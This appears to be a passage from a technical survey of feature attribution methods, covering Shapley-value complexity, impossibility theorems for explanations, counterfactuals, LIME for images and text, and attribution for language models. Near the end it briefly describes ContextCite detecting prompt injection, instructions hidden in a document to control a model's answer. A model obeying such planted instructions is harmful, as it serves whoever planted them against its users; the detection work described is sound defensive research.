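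When features are independent, the marginal and conditional Shapley values agree, and Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that a model's exact Shapley values are fast to compute if and only if its average output is. The "only if" direction follows from completeness. The Shapley values add up to f(x) minus the average output, so once they are known, a single query for f(x) is enough to calculate the average.

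For the other half, suppose we have a program that returns the model's average output for any independent distribution. We want V_k, the sum of the average outputs over all ways of fixing k of the n features at their values in x. Pick a number z, and let each feature take its value from x with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise vary as usual. The new average output, multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ, equals

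V₀ + V₁z + V₂z² + … + V_nzⁿ.

Running the program for n + 1 different values of z gives enough points to determine this polynomial, and therefore every V_k. To get the Shapley value of one feature, we do this for the other features twice, once with that feature on and once with it off.

We can try this on the wage, leaving out the payroll account so that the features are independent. With the wage on, the model is 3 + 2x₂, which averages 4 when savings are unknown and equals 5 when they are present, so the polynomial is 4 + 5z. With the wage off, both values are 0. Half of applicants have a wage, so learning that this applicant has one raises the average by 2 when savings are unknown and by 2.5 when they are present. The mean of these increases is 2.25, the marginal Shapley value from before.

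For a tree, the average output is easy to compute: multiply each leaf's output by the chance of reaching it, then add the results. For a logistic regression, the difficulty depends on which output the user wants to explain. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing the average predicted probability is #P-hard, so computing exact Shapley values for that probability is too. The same model's log-odds are a weighted sum, and its odds are a product of factors, so exact Shapley values for either can be computed quickly.

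### Easy and hard model classes

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) collects known results and adds new ones for the baseline, marginal and conditional versions. It covers independent features, the empirical distribution of a dataset, and hidden Markov models, in which the features depend on one another through a chain of hidden states.

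| Model | Version | Independent | Empirical | Hidden Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, regression ensemble of trees | Baseline, marginal | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| | Conditional | Fast | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Voting ensemble of trees | Baseline | – | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| | Marginal, conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Sigmoid neural network | Baseline | – | Hard | Hard |
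| | Marginal | NP-hard | Hard | NP-hard |
| | Conditional | NP-hard | – | NP-hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network | Baseline | – | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| | Marginal | NP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| | Conditional | NP-hard | – | NP-hard |

"Hard" means a fast algorithm would prove P = NP, which few researchers expect. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. A dash means the table gives no result.

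Linearity makes Shapley values easy to compute for regression ensembles, but it doesn't apply to a majority vote. Marzouk and colleagues show this by turning a logical formula with m clauses into a voting ensemble. They build one tree per clause, which votes yes if the clause is true and an extra feature is on. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote no, so a yes majority requires every clause to be true. When x is all ones and the reference is all zeros, the feature sets cover every possible assignment. The extra feature therefore has a positive baseline Shapley value exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

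Explaining the ensemble's average score instead of its vote avoids this difficulty, but the resulting Shapley values don't explain the vote. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) also finds that the complexity of computing SHAP differs between regression and classification for models that add up one function per feature. It finds no such difference for the other kinds of explanation it studies.

Conditional Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a single decision tree whose marginal values are easy to compute. The marginal computation can treat each background record separately, but the conditional one must divide by the number of records that match x on S, which changes with S. Someone who chooses conditional values for correlated features may therefore have to estimate them, even for a very simple model.

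In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied what makes Shapley values hard to compute for neural networks whose weights and internal signals take only two values. Marginal Shapley values for these networks are fast to compute if the number of neurons per layer stays below a fixed limit, but remain hard to compute if only the number of layers is fixed. The paper also shows that computing exact Shapley values for trees, tree ensembles and linear models is well suited to parallel computing.

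### Why good estimates are still possible

These results concern exact values for the worst model in each class. Sampling guarantees only a small absolute error, which is much easier to achieve. For example, suppose a voting ensemble is built from a formula with 50 variables whose only satisfying assignment sets 25 of them to true. The extra feature then has a Shapley value of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, and permutation sampling would almost certainly return zero. As an explanation of the ensemble's output, zero is accurate to 15 decimal places, though it doesn't help decide whether the formula has a solution.

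A small relative error is much harder to guarantee, because it would require telling 10⁻¹⁶ apart from zero. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that, under standard assumptions, no fast randomised algorithm can guarantee this even for some very simple yes-or-no models. These models output yes if at least one condition from a list holds, where each condition requires at most two features to be on. Leverage SHAP's guarantee includes γ, which has no upper limit, so it doesn't ensure a small relative error, although it resembles a relative guarantee.

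Arenas and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithm can always determine which of two features has the larger Shapley value, even for models of this general kind in which switching a feature on never changes the output from yes to no. A ranking estimated by sampling is therefore least reliable where two values are close, and separating them may take impractically many samples.

The sampling guarantees also take v(S) as given. In the conditional version, v(S) is usually an estimate, and sampling more feature sets doesn't correct an error in it.

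## What an explanation lets a user conclude about the model

Even exact Shapley values don't by themselves establish how a model would score other inputs. If a wage contributed 4 points to a score of 5, a reader will probably assume that a slightly lower wage would lower the score, or that other wage-earners also score well, but neither claim is part of the explanation. Recent theorems establish when such inferences are safe, and for flexible models they often aren't.

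### Guessing the model's response from an attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat an explanation as evidence in a test. The user sees the attributions for one prediction and must use them to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

A feature can have the same attribution in two models even though increasing it raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Suppose two models each have one feature t, with a reference input of 0 and an explained input of 0.5. The first is f(t) = t. The second rises to 1 at t = 0.25, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 0.75. Both output 0 at the reference and 0.5 at the explained input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 0.5 in both. But their slopes at the explained input are +1 and −2, so increasing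 t to 0.6 raises the first model's output to 0.6 and lowers the second's to 0.3.

Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 0.5 answers "yes, it would rise" with probability p. The user is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one. These two probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is, as they would for someone who tossed a coin without reading the explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, if the model class is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Between 0 and 0.75, the second model is 4max(0, t) − 6max(0, t − 0.25), which a network can compute with two hidden units.

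Linearity extends this result to models with several features. Suppose the wage in the running example could take any level between 0 and 1, and add 10x₁(1 − x₁) to f. The added term depends only on the wage and is zero at both the reference and the explained input. By the dummy axiom and completeness, all its attributions are zero, so by linearity the new model has the same attributions as f, (4, 1, 0). But the slope for the wage at (1, 1, 1) changes from 5 to −5. Lowering the wage to 0.9 now raises the score from 5 to 5.4, whereas under f it would lower the score to 4.5. For the same argument to work with marginal Shapley values, the added term's value at the explained input must equal its average, which can be achieved by adding a second bump elsewhere.

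An attribution of zero can be just as misleading. At t = 0.75, the falling model gives the same output as at the reference, so its only feature gets an attribution of zero, even though the output depends only on that feature. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could therefore wrongly clear it. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to this kind of check and to recourse, the question of what a refused applicant could change to get a better decision.

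The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. They are +1 and −2 in the example, which gives the correct answer for small enough changes. They can fail for larger ones, because a curve that rises at x may turn down just beyond it. Han and colleagues' no free lunch theorem establishes a related limit on how well one simple function can fit every neighbourhood, but it doesn't address what a user would infer.

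Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on models trained on eight datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. These tests matter more for practice than the theorem does, because the models were not designed to mislead.

### Asking the model directly

Someone who can compute an attribution can also query the model, so Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. In the one-feature example, a single query at t = 0.6 distinguishes the two models.

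Most questions need a little more care. "Would a higher income help?" leaves open how much higher, and whether other features would change too. Suppose the user settles on raises of up to £5,000 with everything else fixed. The user then draws raises at random, queries the model at each and records how often the score goes up. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of queries needed to estimate this share to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, is

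n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05, about 740 queries give an accuracy of 5 percentage points, and about 18,400 give an accuracy of 1 point. These numbers don't depend on how many features the model has or how nonlinear it is. Both are smaller than the number of queries KernelSHAP used for a single explanation in Patel's comparison.

Direct queries give a statistical answer, not a guarantee for every case. If 300 random raises all increase the score, the user can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such raises would fail to increase it. The exceptions could still include the raise that the applicant is about to receive. Each new question also needs its own queries, and a refused applicant usually can't query the model. An attribution might suggest which questions to ask, but the user would still need queries to answer them.

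Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also start from a specified task and value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They distinguish three quantities: the largest gain in performance anyone could achieve with the explanation, the part of that gain that people's existing decisions don't already capture, and the actual effect of showing people the explanation. An explanation could score high on the first measure and zero on the last if its readers don't know how to use it.

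### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

The theorem about guessing concerns particular questions, whereas Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask whether an explanation supports any conclusion at all about the model's outputs elsewhere (*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, 2026).

One definition of an informative explanation starts from what the user already knows, expressed as a model class F. Learning the prediction f(x) rules out every function in F with a different output at x. Learning the explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a random finite sample of other inputs on which the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of outputs than were possible before the explanation.

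Being informative is a stricter test for an explanation than being true. An explanation that repeats the prediction is accurate but rules out nothing new. For a decision tree, a gradient of zero at x rules out trees with a split exactly at x, but a tree with that split shifted slightly can give the same outputs on the sample, so the gradient is still uninformative.

What the user already knows can make the difference. For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. If the model may also have tiny wiggles, too small to affect its outputs noticeably, the gradient at x could come from a wiggle and is uninformative. Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for other methods:

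| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on both slope and curvature; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| Marginal SHAP values | Trees of any depth; sums of one such tree per feature | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
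| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Closest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The negative results all rely on changing the model at inputs that aren't checked. For any finite sample of inputs other than x, some small ball around x contains none of them. If a function gives the right prediction at x, we can change it inside the ball so that it also has the reported gradient at x, and leave it alone outside. Its outputs on the sample stay the same, so the gradient rules out nothing about them. A limit on the slope doesn't prevent this, because the slope can still change direction as quickly as we like.

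A limit on curvature does prevent it. If the gradient at x has length s and can change by at most β per unit of distance, then at distance r the output differs from f(x) by at most

sr + βr²/2.

If the score is 0.5, the gradient has length 0.1 and the curvature is at most 0.2, the score one unit away must be between 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3 and 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the user knew only the score and that slopes never exceed 1, the score one unit away could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5.

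The same curvature limit also determines how far a feature can be raised with a guarantee that the score won't fall below its current level. If the score rises with slope 0.1 along that feature and the curvature limit is 0.2, the guarantee holds for increases up to 2 × 0.1/0.2 = 1. With a curvature limit of 20, it holds only up to 0.01.

Although SHAP values depend on a much larger part of the input space, the marginal version at x uses only the average output and the outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. With continuous features, a random sample practically never includes such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore match any outputs on the sample and still produce the reported SHAP values. This holds even for models that add up one function per feature, where each SHAP value is exactly that feature's contribution minus its average. Knowing that an income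 of £31,250 contributes 2 points doesn't limit the contribution of £31,251 if the function can jump between them.

When features depend on one another, the model can also hide its behaviour in off-manifold inputs. Günther and colleagues prove this for data on a diagonal line, where the two features are always equal. The running example has the same weakness. Compare f with a rival model that has the same baseline Shapley values, (4, 1, 0), for the same applicant:

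| Wage | Savings | Payroll account | f | Rival | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | −1 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

A reader of (4, 1, 0) would expect a wage to be worth more than savings. But under the rival model, a real applicant with only savings scores 3 and a wage-earner without savings scores 0. The reader can infer from completeness that an applicant with nothing scores 0, but the explanation doesn't limit the scores of the other two kinds of applicant. Conditional Shapley values use only real applicants and would distinguish the two models. For the rival, they are 0.33 for the wage, 2.33 for savings and 0.33 for the payroll account, compared with 1.083, 0.833 and 1.083 for f.

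Günther and colleagues show that the negative results also hold for any finite set of explanations, because a flexible enough model can be adjusted separately around each explained input. For anchors, this holds only if the rules don't overlap.

### Certainty and probability

An anchor with 95 per cent precision is uninformative by this definition, which seems too harsh. If ten new cases that meet the rule are drawn at random, the chance that all ten are exceptions is about one in ten trillion. This probability is irrelevant under the definition, which covers only what the user can rule out with certainty. For any sample, however large, some tree in the class has exactly the sampled cases as exceptions and still has 95 per cent precision overall.

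In practice, the model is fixed before the new cases arrive, so its exceptions to the rule can't depend on which cases those are. The anchor then supports a sound conclusion about most new cases that meet the rule. Marginal SHAP values support a weaker conclusion, because subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the model's average output. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the average is 0.2, at most 40 per cent of cases can score 0.5 or more. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. Their negative results therefore matter most to someone who needs a guarantee about a particular case.

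The positive results are also limited. An explanation counts as informative if it restricts the outputs in even a tiny region, and the definition doesn't specify what the restriction is or how a user could find it. For trees of depth K, the proof needs enough test inputs to use up all 2ᴷ leaves. There are eight leaves at depth 3 and about a million at depth 20, and a joint restriction on a million outputs may be of no use to one applicant. Günther and colleagues present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

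### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused, and a counterfactual explanation shows that they would have been accepted with an income of £45,000. The applicant may take this as a target, and assume that £46,000 would also be enough and £44,000 would not.

Whether either assumption is justified depends on how the counterfactual was found. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if it is the closest input with a different decision, and weak if it is merely some input with a different decision. With a strong counterfactual, every closer input gets the original decision. So if only income changes, the applicant would be refused at any income from £30,000 up to £45,000. This is why strong counterfactuals are informative for trees of any depth.

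A weak counterfactual establishes the model's decision at only one point. The model might also approve £38,000, which would make the applicant's target too high. It might even refuse £46,000. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest whose decision changes back very close to the counterfactual. Practical methods search heuristically, so they produce weak counterfactuals.

Even a strong counterfactual guarantees approval only at the point it names, and the applicant most needs to know whether approval extends beyond it. To show this, the lender could report the score at the counterfactual and a limit on how fast the score can change. If the score is 0.2 above the approval threshold and can't change by more than 0.05 for each £1,000 of income, every income within £4,000 of the counterfactual is also approved if nothing else changes. The limit would have to cover the other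 features too, since an applicant who takes a better-paid job may also have a shorter time with their current employer.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

All these results concern one fixed model. An organisation that retrains its model every month may also want the explanation to stay the same when neither the data nor the accuracy has changed much. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of features can't always do this. They consider three properties:

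- Faithful: for each model, the ranking agrees with the order of that model's importance scores.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction.

Suppose two features are collinear (strongly correlated), and training can produce one model that relies more on the first feature and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must put one feature ahead of the other. A stable ranking keeps the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

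The lender's formula f and the version that uses the payroll account in place of the wage are two such models. Their marginal Shapley values rank these two features in opposite orders, so no single ranking fits both models. The conditional values are equal for the two features, which avoids the conflict. But if the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, their conditional values can differ, and Caraker and colleagues prove that the conflict returns when the features have equal effects and similar causal roles.

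The theorem was checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The central result requires only that some models rank the features in opposite orders. It is close to a restatement of that assumption, so the more interesting question is how often such models occur.

Their formulas for the size of the effect rest on further, unproved assumptions about how boosted trees choose splits. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts that the dominant feature gets 5.3 times as many splits as its partner. In their experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The check in Lean confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't test whether the assumptions describe real trees.

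To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. In 52 datasets, at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10 per cent of the models. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset had a correlation of 0.98 and changed order in 48 per cent of comparisons. In a simulated loan dataset, 43 per cent of refused applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal from at least one of 25 models.

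Correlation alone doesn't cause this. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but no pair of features was unstable, because age was about three times as important as length of credit history. The theorem applies fully only to features of nearly equal importance. How close their importance must be is unclear from the paper's simulations. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' effects, one simulation gives a flip rate of 48 per cent and another gives zero.

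The proposed remedy is to train several models, average the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and report a tie where the order is unreliable. On a German credit dataset, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate for one pair from 40 per cent to zero. The breast cancer pair still flipped 30 per cent of the time with 25 models and needed 50.

An averaged explanation describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than any one model, which suits a researcher looking for stable patterns. An applicant refused by a deployed model needs an explanation of that model, even if retraining would have given a different one. Caraker and colleagues argue that using SHAP to audit a model for discrimination amounts to a coin flip when the features are collinear. This is true of audits that retrain the model, but two auditors who compute exact SHAP values for the same deployed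 model, with the same settings, will agree.

### Whether trained models behave like the worst case

The theorems show that misleading models exist in a class, but not that training tends to produce them. How likely an attribution is to mislead depends largely on how strongly nonlinear the model is between the reference and the explained input.

We can estimate the effect with random curves. Let a one-feature model be drawn from a Gaussian process, a standard way of generating random smooth functions, in which outputs at inputs a distance r apart have a correlation of exp(−r²/2). One unit of distance is then roughly how far the input has to move for the output to change substantially. The attribution is the difference between the outputs at x and at the reference. If its correlation with the slope at x is c, the two have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(c)/π, which gives:

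| Distance from the reference to x | Chance that the attribution has the same sign as the slope |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 51% |

When the reference is nearby, the attribution indicates the direction of the model's response fairly well. When the reference is three units away, the attribution is almost useless, even though these curves were not chosen to be difficult, so the typical case is nearly as bad as the worst case.

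Trained models probably fall at various points in this range. Li and colleagues found that linear explanations of neural networks on small tables could work over neighbourhoods about one standard deviation wide, which suggests that these networks curve fairly gently. The output of a tree ensemble changes in steps, so its response to a small change in input can differ from the broad trend. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did poorly on Bilodeau and colleagues' eight datasets, which is a reason to check whether a model varies gently rather than assume it does.

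The worst case matters more when whoever supplies the explanation benefits from misleading readers. A lender that wanted to hide its use of a feature could look for a model like the rival above, which gives real applicants ordinary scores and other inputs whatever scores help hide the feature. Günther and colleagues cite several demonstrations that people can manipulate explanations this way, though their own theorems don't assume bad intent.

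Users may also mistake an explanation of the model for evidence about the data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained deep networks to test whether features marked as important in explanations carry information about the outcome. They found that a feature's importance depended more on how much it stood out than on how informative it was. This extends Haufe and colleagues' warning about suppressor variables from simple formulas to trained networks.

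### Information that would restore the conclusions

A user who can't assume the model is simple needs evidence that it is. Günther and colleagues suggest attaching this evidence to the explanation. For a gradient, it could be a radius around x and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that this makes gradients informative even when the model as a whole has no curvature limit.

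Queries alone can't establish such a limit with certainty because a bump could fit between any finite set of queried inputs, which is also why the negative results hold. Someone has to derive the limit from the model's structure. For a neural network, multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch distances gives a limit on the slope, provided the functions between layers don't stretch them further. This limit is often too loose to help. If each of three layers can stretch distances threefold, the limit is 27, and a score 0.2 above the threshold is guaranteed to stay above it only within a distance of 0.007. Developers can instead build a network so that its output never changes faster than a chosen rate. ExpO also encourages smoothness but checks only the neighbourhoods of training inputs, so it provides no guarantee.

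Some conclusions can be justified by computing the explanation differently. Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and drop the features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can affect the model's outputs even if its SHAP value is zero for every real input, because the model's outputs at off-manifold inputs can cancel that effect in the SHAP calculation. Their solution is to average over artificial records as well, made by drawing each feature's value independently from the data. A small average then implies that dropping the feature would have little effect on the model's outputs.

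Some of these artificial records will be off-manifold inputs. Including them in the average makes conclusions about real cases safe, because marginal SHAP values already depend on them.

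## Images, text and language models

A table of loan applications is already divided into features, but for a photograph or an essay, someone has to decide what the features are and how to remove one. If the model writes text, they also have to decide which number to explain. These decisions affect the explanation as much as the choice of neighbourhood or value function does.

### Dividing up an image

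Single pixels are too small to mean much, so LIME groups them into superpixels, patches of similar colour. By default it removes a patch by painting over it with the patch's average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, point out that this hardly changes a patch that is already nearly uniform, such as plain sky, so the patch's coefficient can be near zero even if the model relies on it.

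Superpixels suit photographs better than scanned documents. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort scans into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel methods, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition software draws around each piece of text.

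| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

R² is 1 when the surrogate matches the model perfectly. Some of the improvement in agreement comes from having fewer regions to rank. Agreement fell to 0.62, below SLIC's score, when a fine grid was added to the text boxes.

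The choice of regions also affected whether LIME exposed a fault in the classifier. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that give away their type, and classifiers learn to rely on them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. LIME with SLIC ranked the code among its top five regions in five of those 15, and about 39th on average in the other ten, so an auditor using SLIC alone would have missed the shortcut in most of them. The comparison favours text boxes, because it leaves out any document where only SLIC picked out the code.

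### What LIME computes for images and text

For images, LIME hides each patch with probability one half. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, with many samples and a very wide kernel, the coefficient of patch j settles at

β_j = 2(E[f | patch j visible] − E[f]).

This equals the average output with the patch visible minus the average output with it hidden. For the running example, it gives (4, 1, 0), the same as LIME without a kernel.

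*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how LIME deletes words from a text by default. LIME first picks the number of words to delete uniformly at random from 1 to d, where d is the number of distinct words in the text. It then chooses that many distinct words at random and removes every occurrence of each.

The two sampling rules treat interactions differently. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if p particular patches or words are all present. Each of them gets a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1) in an image and, by Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)) in a long text. These are the values for a wide kernel, with the Shapley value for comparison:

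| Pieces needed | LIME for images | LIME for text | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

A shape that spans ten patches almost disappears from the explanation, because only one in 1,024 random images shows all ten. LIME for text is more likely to delete just a few words, so long phrases stay intact more often.

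Both analyses prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so its explanations of small decision trees are easy to predict. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are 1 when these words are present and 0 when they are absent, the model is z₁ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃. With a wide kernel, LIME therefore gives "food" a coefficient of about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times at its default width on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, and the results closely matched their predictions for that width.

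As with tables, changing the kernel width can reverse a coefficient's sign. In one of their examples, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Their theorem requires far more than the default 5,000 samples, although the formulas again work well in practice.

### The link to Integrated Gradients

If an image model is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weight λ_u on pixel u, LIME's coefficient for a patch is

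Σ λ_u(x_u − x′_u), summed over the pixels in the patch,

where x′_u is the replacement colour. This holds at every kernel width. A neural network isn't linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui approximate it by replacing λ_u with the network's average slope along the straight line from x′ to x. Each term is then the pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution, so LIME's coefficient should be close to the sum of Integrated Gradients over the patch.

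They tested this by comparing the five highest-ranked patches under each method, dividing the number of patches in both lists by the number in at least one. On small images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On full-size photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks, compared with about 0.05 for random choices. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share, on average, between two and three of their five patches. For large networks, the link is therefore useful for understanding LIME but too loose for one method to replace the other. The link fails completely for a random forest, because the gradients are zero.

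### Which number to explain when the output is text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual way to explain an answer is to keep it fixed and calculate how its probability changes when part of the prompt is missing. This takes only one pass through the model for each altered prompt, but it requires access to the token probabilities. The alternative is to generate a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original.

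Nguyen (2026) explains in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that these approaches answer different questions. Nguyen asks researchers to specify the score, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates it and which features can receive credit. The choice of features matters because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict "noir". But to find out which English word "noir" comes from, a reader needs to limit the credit to the prompt.

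In Nguyen's test on 120 questions, Integrated Gradients gave 29 per cent of the credit for a token to the model's own earlier tokens and 25 per cent to the question. The question also influenced those earlier tokens, so its 25 per cent share does not measure its full influence. Someone who overlooks this indirect influence when investigating a false statement in a summary could wrongly conclude that the source document did not contribute to it.

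### ContextCite: a sparse surrogate for an answer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, attribute an answer to parts of the material supplied with a question, such as a news article. The method adapts LIME as follows:

1. Split the material into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random half or so of the sources, and calculate the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
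4. Repeat for n random deletions, fit a weighted sum to the results with the Lasso, and report its coefficients.

Log-odds suit a weighted sum better than probabilities do. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.5, and deleting either of two sentences lowers it to 0.1. Adding the two drops gives a predicted probability of −0.3 with both sentences gone, whereas adding the changes in log-odds gives 0.012. The Lasso allows n to be smaller than the number of sources, because usually only a few sources affect the answer. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for 98 sentences. To explain one statement in an answer, the user keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed and explains the probability of that statement alone.

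Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three summarisation and question-answering datasets. They measured fidelity by how far the answer's log-probability dropped when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sources, and by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and deleting one source at a time. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

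The scores measure how much each sentence influenced the answer, so a sentence that the model misreads should get a high score even if it contradicts the answer. This makes the method useful for detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to control the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instructions first more than 95 per cent of the time.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX: searching for interactions

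*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions between words, such as "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress", which separate scores for each word don't show. There are many possible interactions to search, since 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or four.

SPEX avoids checking every group by writing the model's output as a Fourier sum over sets of features:

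f(mask) = Σ_S F(S) × (−1)^(number of features in S that are present).

In the running example with a zero reference, F is 2 for the empty set, −2 for the wage, −0.5 for savings and 0.5 for the pair. The other four sets have coefficients of zero. SPEX relies on language models having a similar pattern, in which only a few coefficients are large and most of those belong to small sets. It finds them in three steps:

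1. Combine eight random masks in all 256 possible ways and query the model on each combination. A Fourier transform of the outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and gives the total for each bin. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. Switch a chosen group of words in every mask, from present to absent or the reverse, and query again. F(S) changes sign if S contains an odd number of the switched words. SPEX takes these groups from an error-correcting code, so the pattern of signs identifies S even when smaller coefficients add noise.
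3. Do the same with two more sets of eight masks. Subtract each coefficient found from the other bins that contain it, which may reveal more, and repeat.

With the settings Kang and colleagues used, SPEX needs about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂n queries for n features. They tested it on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews, and on Llama-3.2-3B, which answered questions about supplied texts. On long inputs, SPEX's R² on 10,000 new random masks was up to about 20 per cent higher than that of methods that score each feature separately. SPEX was also better at finding the groups of sentences that people had marked as necessary for an answer.

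One case study gave GPT-4o mini a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. The model was wrong 92.1 per cent of the time, rejecting the statement that one should not pull the lever. SHAP gave the strongest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among these two occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

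*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries by using another regularity. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the groups formed by removing one word from it usually do too. In two tasks, this held more than 80 per cent of the time. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits boosted trees to the outputs, because such trees are good at finding this kind of pattern. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two tasks.

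Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on DistilBERT, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters and CLIP, which matches images to captions. They used between 2n log₂n and 8n log₂n queries. On 1,000 new masks, ProxySPEX's R² averaged about 15 to 25 per cent higher than a Lasso's. On reviews and captions, it reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. It can fail when a large interaction contains no important smaller groups, and a reader still has to interpret a long list of interactions.

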